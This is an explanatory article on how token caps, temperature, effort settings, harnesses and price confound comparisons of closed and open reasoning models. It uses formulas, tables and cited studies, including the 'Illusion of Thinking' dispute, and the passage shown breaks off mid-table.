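# Token limits, temperature settings and price as confounds when comparing closed and open reasoning models

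## What a reasoning model's score depends on, and when a setting becomes a confound

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before giving a final answer. Developers keep closed models private and sell access to them, while they publish open models for anyone to download. Evaluators compare the two kinds by giving them the same questions and counting correct answers. The count also depends on how much each model could write, how randomly it chose its words, and how many attempts the evaluator could pay for. If these conditions differ between two models, they may explain some or all of the gap in scores, which many readers take as a measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

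### Basic terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and they produce a response one token at a time. Reasoning tokens are those a model produces while working towards its answer. Developers of closed models often hide them from the user but charge for them as output. OpenAI estimates in its developer guide (as of November 2026) that one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

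A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. A closed model's weights are private, so the evaluator sends each question to an interface run by the developer or a licensed cloud company, and receives text and a token count in return. The evaluator can change only some settings through this interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an evaluator or any hosting company can run it.

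Several settings limit or influence how much a model writes. The output cap is the largest number of tokens one response may contain, including reasoning. A response that reaches the cap before it is finished is called a truncated response, and it often has no answer to grade. The total token budget is the number of tokens a model may use on a whole task, over all its calls and tool uses. An effort setting is a labelled control (low, medium, high and so on) that adjusts how much a model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. Comparing two models at their default settings can mean comparing different effort levels. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra defaults to medium effort and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to the maximum.

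Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each next token. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely one.

The list price is the published price per million input or output tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives list prices recorded in October 2026 for two models on the same cloud service. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cost about 15 and 62 cents. The realised cost is what a task or benchmark cost to run, which is the price multiplied by the tokens used. A page on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens followed by a 300-token answer, billed as about 3,300 output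 tokens. At the Opus 5.5 price, that would cost 6.6 cents, including 0.6 cents for the visible answer. Cost per correct answer is the realised cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of correct answers.

### The score as a function of model, tasks and settings

Let S(M, D, c) be the expected share of tasks in a set D that model M solves under settings c. These settings include everything outside the model's weights that the evaluator or the interface determines: output cap, temperature, effort, number of attempts, prompt, the software that runs the model and the software that grades it. A published score is an estimate of S for one particular c.

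Yang and colleagues use a more detailed version, A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B). Here π is the procedure for arriving at an answer, such as a single attempt or a vote over several attempts. I is the information the model can see, E is the environment it acts in, H is the harness (the software that passes text and tool calls back and forth), and B is the budget. All five fall under c in the shorter notation. They write that the measured rate estimates A for the stated configuration and is not an intrinsic property of the model.

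The dependence on c can be very large. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 school math problems in the GSM8K test. He varied the output cap and kept the weights, prompts, temperature and scoring rule the same. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. Settings that few papers report also matter. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which five programs ran the same reasoning model with the same weights and prompts, and their GSM8K scores spread over 16.6 points. For models that work as agents, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

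Now suppose an evaluator runs model M₁ under settings c₁ and model M₂ under settings c₂. The gap in their scores splits into two parts:

S(M₁, D, c₁) − S(M₂, D, c₂) = [S(M₁, D, c₁) − S(M₂, D, c₁)] + [S(M₂, D, c₁) − S(M₂, D, c₂)]

The first bracket, the model term, is the difference between the models under the same settings. The second, the settings term, is the difference that changing the settings makes to M₂ alone. The evaluator wants the model term but observes only the sum. The sum equals the model term when c₁ and c₂ are the same, or when changing from one to the other has no effect on M₂. In Verma's experiment, M₁ and M₂ are the same model, so the model term is zero and the settings term accounts for the whole gap of 41.63 points between the 1,024-token and 256-token runs.

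Even when the settings are equal, the model term can change with the c the evaluator chooses. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept the cap at 256 tokens, the model used up the whole allowance on its reasoning and accuracy was 8.4%. Anyone comparing the two modes at that cap would conclude that reasoning makes the model much worse at arithmetic. Deciding what to hold equal is therefore a separate problem from checking whether anything is equal.

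Price affects a model's score only through the evaluator's choices. The same response earns the same mark whether it cost one cent or ten, but an evaluator may respond to a high price by choosing a lower effort setting, a lower token limit or fewer attempts.

### What counts as a confound

A confound is a condition that differs between the models being compared and affects the score, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the models themselves. A difference in settings may have too little effect to count as a confound. In Verma's runs, doubling the cap from 512 to 1,024 tokens added only 1.14 points, because just 3% of responses were reaching the lower cap. If two similarly verbose models had been run on GSM8K, one with each cap, the difference in caps would have had little effect on the comparison.

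A setting that does affect the score also stops being a confound once the evaluator can measure its effect separately, for example by running one of the models under both settings and changing nothing else. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, re-ran 11 of 12 models with a uniform cap of 512 tokens after caps had varied by model in the original release. Five of the models also went through a different provider in the new run, so the paper attributes the change in scores to the configuration as a whole rather than to the cap alone.

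An interface's rules can introduce a confound that the evaluator didn't choose. SecEval, a cybersecurity test, allows a model five output tokens, which is enough to answer with a letter. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models, requires a limit of at least 16. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that every request to GPT-5.4 therefore failed, and the grading script searched the error messages for letters. This produced a score of 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was 16 tokens. Verma's 8-token run shows that software on an evaluator's own machine need not have such a minimum. An open-weight model could therefore have answered under the original limit and appeared to beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin.

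Random noise comes from chance in which tokens the model samples and which questions the evaluator chooses. Unlike a confound, it shrinks as the evaluator adds runs and questions. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 once on each of 30 command-line tasks, and it solved 43.3% of them, which gives a standard error of about 9 points. Four times as many tasks would halve that error. Repeating Verma's 256-token run a hundred times would give about 52% each time, so the interval around the score would be very narrow, but the score would still be a poor measure of what the model can do.

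Contamination of the test set means that a model met the questions or their answers in training. It depends on the relation between M and D, so making c equal does not remove it. Yang and colleagues excluded every task that a model had seen during development of the benchmark and fixed the final list of 350 tasks before any evaluation run. These precautions prevent them from tuning their methods to the test, but cannot rule out contamination, because the tasks come from existing collections that a developer could have used in training.

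Limits built into a product are harder to classify. Suppose a closed model's interface lets no one set the temperature. A company deciding which model to buy will face that limit in daily use, so for that company the limit is part of the product and belongs with M. A researcher who wants to know which developer trained the better reasoner has to count the same limit under c, where it may be a confound. The five-token limit in SecEval came from the test's own script, so it is not a product limit, and GPT-5.4's customers would not face it. Whether a restriction is a confound therefore depends on the question, and if an evaluator does not state the question, readers have to guess it.

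### A case from a study of content moderation

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) is a small and fairly typical example. Davidson showed six reasoning models pairs of synthetic social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Davidson then compared the length of the models' reasoning with the time that 1,854 people took over the same pairs. The outcome is a token count rather than a score, but the comparison works the same way.

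According to the supporting information, Davidson set the temperature to zero on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, but OpenAI's o3 did not have that option. The controls on reasoning also differed.

| Model | Weights | Temperature | Control on reasoning | Mean reasoning tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | No option | Highest effort setting | 303.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0 | Model decides how much to reason | 897.9 |
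| Grok 4 | Closed | 0 | No option | 1,600.3 |
| Kimi-VL 16B | Open | 0.8 | Output cap of 4,096 tokens | 414.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open | 1.0 | Output cap of 16,384 tokens | 2,101.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open | 1.0 | Output cap of 4,096 tokens | 780.5 |

*The caps are those of the main runs; Davidson retried the few pairs that had no valid answer with larger ones.*

The main finding holds despite these differences. When both posts contained the same slur, so that the slur no longer indicated the answer, every model reasoned for longer, by 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 107% for o3, about 222% for Grok 4 and 306% for Qwen 3.5. People took 31% longer. Each percentage compares a model with itself on easier and harder pairs under the same settings, so the settings term drops out, even for o3, which ran at a temperature nobody outside OpenAI could choose.

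Comparisons across the rows of the table are harder to interpret. Grok 4 wrote more than five times as many reasoning tokens as o3, which could reflect the models, the controls on reasoning, the temperature or some mixture. Davidson also warns that the counts are not directly comparable, because the models tokenize text and images differently. The order of the percentages is uncertain too, because a model at its highest effort setting may reason at length even about easy pairs, which would make its increase on hard ones look smaller.

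The study also doesn't show how much the temperature mattered. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 again at a different temperature would have given some idea. A full repeat would have been a real expense, since each closed-model experiment cost between $350 and $700, but a sample of the 27,810 pairs might have been enough.

### Closed does not mean restricted, and open does not mean free

Closed models differ in whether they let the evaluator set the temperature. In Davidson's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 accepted a temperature, unlike o3. Davidson chose the settings that produced the widest temperature difference in the table, between zero and 1.0, by running the open-weight models at the values their developers recommend. Temperature control can also change between versions of a model. Google's later Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini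 3.6 Flash*.

Some developers of open-weight models are stricter than that on their own interfaces. As of late 2026, Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of Kimi K3 at 1.0 and rejects any other value. The restriction is not in the weights, since NVIDIA also hosts Kimi K3 and allows temperatures from 0 to 1, with output capped at 65,536 tokens, according to its *Request response from the model*. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, accepts a temperature setting in thinking mode without an error but ignores it, according to its *Thinking Mode* page in mid-2026, so an evaluator's records can show a setting that never took effect.

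Evaluators who have the hardware can avoid all of these rules by running the weights themselves. Davidson used four mid-range processors per model, but those models had between 9 and 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors and notes that the previous generation requires at least sixteen. Many evaluators will instead use the largest open-weight models through somebody else's interface and be subject to its limits. Their results may also differ somewhat between hosts. Moonshot AI advises testers to use its own service because some third-party hosts show "noticeable accuracy drift". Moonshot has an interest in saying so because it sells that service, but the 16.6-point spread between programs running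 identical weights makes the warning credible.

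## Output caps and unfinished answers

An output cap applies to reasoning as well as the answer, so a model that reasons at length can reach the cap before it finishes and lose marks on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Even when two models have the same cap, one may reach it far more often than the other.

### How a cap turns unfinished work into a zero

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models by reinforcement learning, describes how output caps usually lead to unfinished answers. An evaluator sets a cap, often copying it from an earlier test of models that answered without reasoning. The new model reasons first and reaches the cap before it gives its answer. The grading script finds no answer and gives a score of zero.

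An evaluator may not notice that a reply has hit the output cap. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer described replies that stopped at exactly 2,048 output tokens with no visible text, because reasoning had used the whole allowance. Sometimes the connection dropped, but at other times the API marked the reply as completed. A script that relied on that status would have recorded an empty answer as a finished one. The request worked once the developer raised the limit substantially.

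An output cap can leave one model's answers unfinished far more often than another's. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models' accounts of history vary with language and national identity, ran two Chinese reasoning models with a fixed output budget. GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in about 23% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. The researchers then switched off reasoning for both models and gave MiniMax a larger budget, which raised the rates to about 95% and 99%. This also changed what the study was measuring, because both models now answered without reasoning first.

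A higher cap doesn't help every response that breaks off. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined fine-tuned open-weight models whose reasoning sometimes ended without a final answer. In one case, 41.8% of responses to chemistry questions broke off, nearly all of them at the limit of 32,768 tokens. On the GSM8K math problems, 55.1% broke off, but only 0.4% had reached the limit. In the rest, the model produced its end-of-text marker partway through its reasoning. A higher cap might have let the model finish some of the chemistry answers, but it would have made almost no difference on the math problems.

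### The score as a function of the cap

Let B be the cap, and let L be the number of tokens a model needs to reach the end of its answer. If a response without an answer earns nothing, the expected score is

S(B) = P(correct and L ≤ B)

Here "correct" means that the model would give the right answer if nothing stopped it. The same quantity can be written as

S(B) = S(∞) − P(correct and L > B)

where S(∞) is the score with no cap. The subtracted term is the share of questions on which the cap costs the model a right answer. If the cap truncates a share t of the responses, and a share q of those would have been right, the loss is t × q. Two models with the same S(∞) can therefore have different scores at the same cap, and the one that writes more before it reaches its correct answers will have the lower one.

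The formula assumes that the cap stops the model without affecting what it writes up to that point. If so, raising the cap can never lower the expected score. The assumption fails if the evaluator tells the model its token limit, or if the interface shortens the reasoning to fit, because the model then produces a different response.

L counts tokens up to the end of the answer, which may come before the end of the response. In Verma's test of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the responses reached the cap and only 40.8% finished, yet the model scored 51.55%. At least 10.75 points must therefore have come from responses that the cap cut off after they had given a number the grader accepted. This is less likely in reasoning mode, where the answer comes after the reasoning.

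Verma argues that a score isn't a clean estimate of capability if the truncation rate, the share of responses that stop at the cap, is high. At 512 tokens, only 3% of responses reached the cap, so truncation could explain at most 3 of the roughly 8 points still missing from the score. When the rate is close to zero, Verma advises looking for the cause of a low score in the model, the prompt and the grading software.

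### Two equal models under the same cap

Suppose a closed model and an open model would each solve 80% of a test without an output cap. The evaluator sets a cap that truncates 10% of the closed model's responses and 35% of the open model's. Half of the truncated responses would have been right.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no cap | 80% | 80% |
| Responses truncated | 10% | 35% |
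| Right answers lost to the cap | 5% | 17.5% |
| Score if truncated responses count as wrong | 75% | 62.5% |
| Score if the evaluator drops them | 83.3% | 96.2% |
| Possible range of the score with no cap | 75% to 85% | 62.5% to 97.5% |

If truncated responses count as wrong, the closed model leads by 12.5 points. If the evaluator drops them, the open model leads by almost 13 points, scoring 96.2% (62.5 out of 65) to the closed model's 83.3% (75 out of 90). The scoring rule alone reverses the ranking, and both rankings are wrong because the models are equally good.

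Dropping truncated responses makes the test easier by removing hard questions, and it removes more of them for the open model. The score among finished responses is (S(∞) − tq)/(1 − t), which equals S(∞) only when q equals S(∞), meaning that truncated responses would have been right as often as responses overall. This is unlikely, because models tend to write more on hard questions. In the example, truncated responses would have been right only 50% of the time, compared with 80% for all responses.

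An evaluator who sees only the capped run knows t but not q. The possible score is lowest if every truncated response would have been wrong and highest if every one would have been right, so the range is as wide as the truncation rate. In the example, the closed model's whole range lies inside the open model's, so the evaluator can't tell which is better without rerunning the truncated questions with a higher cap.

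### How evaluators score truncated responses

Published evaluations follow different rules for unfinished answers. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, counts a response that reaches 65,536 tokens as incorrect, on the grounds that finishing is part of solving the problem. The paper compares a model before and after further training, which also made truncation less common, so some of the gain could come from finishing more often. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison on only the items where neither version's response was truncated. Unlike the example above, this removes the same items for both versions, but the remaining items are probably still easier than the full set.

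*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, also gives no credit for truncated responses. In six evaluations of Qwen models, seventeen responses were cut off after using all 32,768 tokens on reasoning. The study records these separately from requests that returned nothing, because the model had received the question and worked on it.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It tests sixteen open-weight models and excludes trials that overflow, so as not to penalise models that write at length. This is reasonable because some models ran on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which restricted how much text they could handle, so some of the overflow reflected the hardware. The study's main finding, that models fail to detect contradictions, comes mostly from ordinary wrong answers and doesn't depend on these exclusions. However, excluding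 trials can leave very few. One result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is based on 7 trials, while the other models have 20.

*Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of how models explore a scene to answer questions about it, combines the two approaches. It scores truncated responses as unanswered, but leaves a model out of the ranking in any setting where truncation or an overfull context affects more than 15% of its responses. The rule excluded two small Qwen3.5 models in most settings and Gemma 4 in one, where 29.5% of its runs overflowed. All three are open-weight. In the example above, the same rule would rank the closed model at 75% and leave the open model out. That is better than a false ranking, but readers would learn little about how open models compare.

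Closed models have the same problem. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) ran GPT-5 at medium effort on binary addition and counted truncated responses as wrong. Between 3% and 25% of the responses were truncated, depending on the format of the problem. Truncation was most common at intermediate problem sizes, so in three of the four formats accuracy didn't fall steadily as the problems grew. Dropping the truncated responses would have raised accuracy at some of these sizes by up to 0.58 on a 0-to-1 scale. It wouldn't have changed GPT-5's overall grade on any task, because the study grades on a coarser scale.

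### Separating five outcomes

A record of only right and wrong answers isn't enough to apply any of these rules later. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) assigns every paid call to exactly one of five outcomes. The last column of this table is inferred from Moon's definitions.

| Outcome | Condition | Could a higher cap help? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains a valid final answer, and it is right | Not needed |
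| Wrong | The response contains a valid final answer, and it is wrong | No, unless the model would have gone on to revise it |
| No answer at the cap | There is no valid final answer, and the response used up its cap | Yes |
| Other no answer | The call succeeded and stayed under the cap, but there is no valid final answer | No |
| Provider failure | The request timed out, or the provider rejected it or had a server error | No, but running it again might |

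Moon first looks for a valid final answer and grades any it finds, even if the response then hit the cap. The truncated responses that earned marks in Verma's test would therefore count as correct. Moon checks whether the response hit the cap only when there is no valid answer. Moon also saves each raw response and extracts the answer from the saved copy, so that a fault in the evaluator's own software can't cause a billed response to be recorded as a provider failure.

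Moon used this scheme in an experiment on effort settings, with 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American high-school math contest, and a cap of 64,000 tokens. None of the 360 calls in the main experiment ended at the cap, and only one used more than 90% of it, so the cap doesn't explain the scores. In preliminary runs, when Moon sent the same problem to the same model several times, some calls gave a wrong answer after relatively few tokens and others used all 64,000 without answering. An ordinary score would count both as errors, although they used very different numbers of tokens and only the unfinished calls might have reached a correct answer with a higher cap. A call that stops at the cap also doesn't show how many more tokens it would have needed.

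### Unequal caps in a benchmark of proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and complete formal proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models through several companies' interfaces, and the output caps varied widely.

| Models | Output cap (tokens) | Control on reasoning |
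|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini | 72,000 | High effort |
| GPT-5.2 | 112,000 | High effort, with 64,000 extra tokens for reasoning on some tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, serial mode | 21,333 | 12,000 tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, batch mode | 64,000 | 16,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5, batch mode | 64,000 | 32,000 tokens |
| Models reached through OpenRouter | 32,000 on most tasks | High effort |
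| Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models | None set | Mostly provider defaults |

In serial mode, the evaluator sends one request at a time and waits for the reply. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that Anthropic imposed the limit of 21,333 tokens and supported higher values only in streaming mode, which sends the reply piece by piece as the model writes it. The limit therefore came from how they called the model, and streaming would have avoided it. The restriction may also have been temporary or possible to work around, since Moon sent non-streaming requests with a cap of 64,000 tokens to two newer Claude models in July 2026.

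The difference in caps affected the published results less than one might expect from the figures of 72,000 and 21,333. Most of the Claude results came from batch mode, which had a cap of 64,000 and in which the evaluator submits many requests together and collects the replies later. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used serial mode, with its cap of 21,333, to fill in missing items and retry failures. The lower cap therefore applied mainly to questions that the model had already failed to answer usably, which may well include those that needed the most reasoning.

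The limits on reasoning differed more than the output caps did. Sonnet 4.5 could use up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning in batch mode, while GPT-5 could use whatever part of its 72,000 tokens the answer didn't take up. Hermes 4, an open-weight model run through OpenRouter, had less than a third of GPT-5.2's allowance on most tasks.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a shortage of output space can't explain failures on ProofGrid, because the problems and their solutions take up only a few pages. That is true of the finished proof but not of the reasoning before it. They note in their appendix that some reasoning models frequently exhausted their output budget on difficult tasks.

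They handled this by rerunning malformed replies and failed calls, typically at least three times. Replies that were still incomplete counted as answers and scored zero, while questions that never got a reply were left out of the model's score. Rerunning makes sense when a server is at fault, but it can favour models that overflow the output cap. Suppose a model overflows on half its attempts at a question and is right whenever it finishes. Its success rate is 50% with one attempt and about 94% with up to three repeats. A second model that always finishes and is right half the time gets no repeats, so it stays at 50%.

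These differences in settings contribute an unknown amount to a ProofGrid gap between, say, GPT-5.2 and Hermes 4, but they don't show that any particular ranking is wrong.

### Cutting reasoning short on purpose

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, limited models' tokens to see how accuracy would change. They tested three closed models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1) and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran each model under five instructions: to reason only in code, only in plain-language comments, in both, in ordinary step-by-step text, or not at all. For each combination of model, test and instruction, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit. They then ran the models on AIME problems with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number.

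With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned step by step and 53% when it answered directly. With 30% of its usual tokens, the figures were 7% and 47%. Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with step-by-step reasoning at the 10% limit and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 solved 83% with step-by-step reasoning at the 10% limit, where GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved none. At the 30% limit, Gemini solved 43% when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in comments. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but 53% against 17% would be 16 correct answers against 5.

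Su, Purushothaman and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model into wrong answers. The cap formula offers a simpler explanation. A direct answer is short enough to fit under the limit, while a long chain of reasoning may be cut off before it reaches an answer. Moon's categories would help to separate these explanations, since they distinguish wrong answers from responses that hit the cap without an answer.

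Some results also suggest that the limits may not always have taken effect. Cutting a direct answer to half its usual length should often remove the answer, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 still solved 53% under that limit. Grok 4.1 performed nearly as well with only a tenth of its normal tokens. It may normally write far more than it needs, or the limit may not have covered its hidden reasoning. The paper leaves the cause to future work.

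Tight token limits did not consistently hurt closed models more than open ones, or the reverse. At the 30% limit, the closed model GPT-5.1 scored between 10% and 27% across the conditions in which it reasoned, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 7% and 47% across the conditions reported. Grok 4.1, also closed, stayed at 80% to 90%. Under the same tight cap, a closed model could therefore look much better than DeepSeek or about the same, depending on which closed model the evaluator chose.

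### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about output caps began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
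- In Checker Jumping, it swaps two rows of checkers.
- In River Crossing, it ferries pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be together.
- In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning on puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini on some tasks. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a cap of 64,000 tokens, and each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

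Accuracy fell to nearly zero once puzzles exceeded a certain size, which differed by model and type of puzzle. The models also used fewer reasoning tokens as puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how well the models can reason.

Critics pointed to the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the solution. The model had to list every move. The blogger thezvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes an early replication that put the cost at 10 tokens per move, which gives these figures:

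| Disks | Minimum moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

With 13 disks, the list alone exceeds the cap, so the model scores zero however well it reasons. With 12 disks, the list fits if the reasoning takes no more than about 23,000 tokens. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) makes the same argument using an estimate of 8 tokens per move, which also puts the limit at about 13 disks. In the results that Shojaee and colleagues reported, however, accuracy had already begun to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, so the paper is wrong to say that the position of this "resource cliff" matches the failures they found.

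*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) initially seemed to explain the earlier failures as well. The first version assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at each step. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token cap allows only six or seven disks by the corrected arithmetic, close to where the models failed. But readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and accepts that most models failed well before it. Lawsen, who wrote the reply with Claude Opus, later said it was meant as a joke, according to The Decoder.

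The corrected reply argues instead that models stop early on their own. It cites a response in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If this is common, the failures still don't measure reasoning, but the cap doesn't cause them either. In Moon's scheme, such a response would not count as "no answer at the cap", and a higher cap wouldn't change it.

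Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of the paper. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks within about the first 100 of 1,023. This is strong evidence that the cap wasn't the cause, because a cap can cut a response short but can't put an illegal move in the part already written. The early errors also count against Lawsen's revised argument, because a model that only stopped early would leave a short but legal list. The critics' arithmetic was right for puzzles with more than 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those from the results.

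Another of Lawsen's objections is stronger. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised paper leaves out those sizes and notes that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks instead of a list of moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models can write the algorithm, but not that they can carry it out. When Shojaee and colleagues included the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

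In a later rerun, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without reasoning), DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 up to 8 disks with a cap of only 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, although no response was truncated. They ran each condition once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain, but the cap can't have caused the collapse at this size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 performed worse when they could make one move at a time and see the result, because they got stuck in loops.

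*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves per request, so that no single reply had to be long. In ten trials at each size, the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. The paper concluded that output limits were not the only cause of the original failures. In River Crossing, by contrast, once the tests included only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

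If the cap isn't the cause, the failures may come from small errors adding up over a long list of moves rather than from a basic failure of reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability p^m. At 99% per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7 and 8% for 8. This looks like a collapse, although the model is as reliable on the last move as on the first. Khan and colleagues made the same point with 13 disks, where even 99.99% per move gives a 44% chance of a perfect solution.

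*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks. Accuracy fell as c grew, along the curve that the paper's model of accumulating errors predicts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also supports the idea, since its system completed more than a million steps of Tower of Hanoi without a mistake by dividing the work into small steps. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks.

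Newer models solve harder puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most kinds reliably up to level 5 or 6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking typically failed between levels 1 and 3 on the puzzles with many constraints or planning steps.

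Access to tools can matter more than the choice of model. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different task, based on circuits of increasing depth. At a depth of 127, each model answered 3 of 100 questions correctly without tools. When they could run code, Sol answered all 50 questions correctly and Opus answered 49 of 50. According to the paper, every request without tools completed at this depth, so failed requests did not cause the low scores. Ruling out the output cap as well would require token counts, because OpenAI's interface has marked replies as completed when they had run out of tokens.

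## Total token budgets on long tasks

A model that works as an agent calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. No single response has to be long, so the output cap often matters less than the total token budget, which covers all the calls. When the budget runs out, the run stops and the task usually counts as failed.

Total token budgets on long tasks can reach tens of millions of tokens, largely because each call normally resends the whole conversation so far. An evaluator who counts input tokens therefore counts the same text many times. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the hundredth call sends about 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about 10 million. An evaluator who counts only output tokens would record a small fraction of that for the same work, so a budget means little unless the evaluator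 says which tokens it includes.

### Success against tokens used

A curve of success against tokens used shows how much the budget matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define it as follows. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first did so. The curve for that run is

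Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve for the model is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

The height of the curve at t is the share of runs that reached a correct answer within t tokens. The curve never falls, because successful runs stay counted. One set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget if, as with output caps, the limit itself doesn't change how the model works.

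A score at one token budget is a single point on a model's curve of score against budget, and the curves of two models can cross. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while model B solves 25% and 60%. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, the curves cross at about 3.2 million tokens.

| Budget | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
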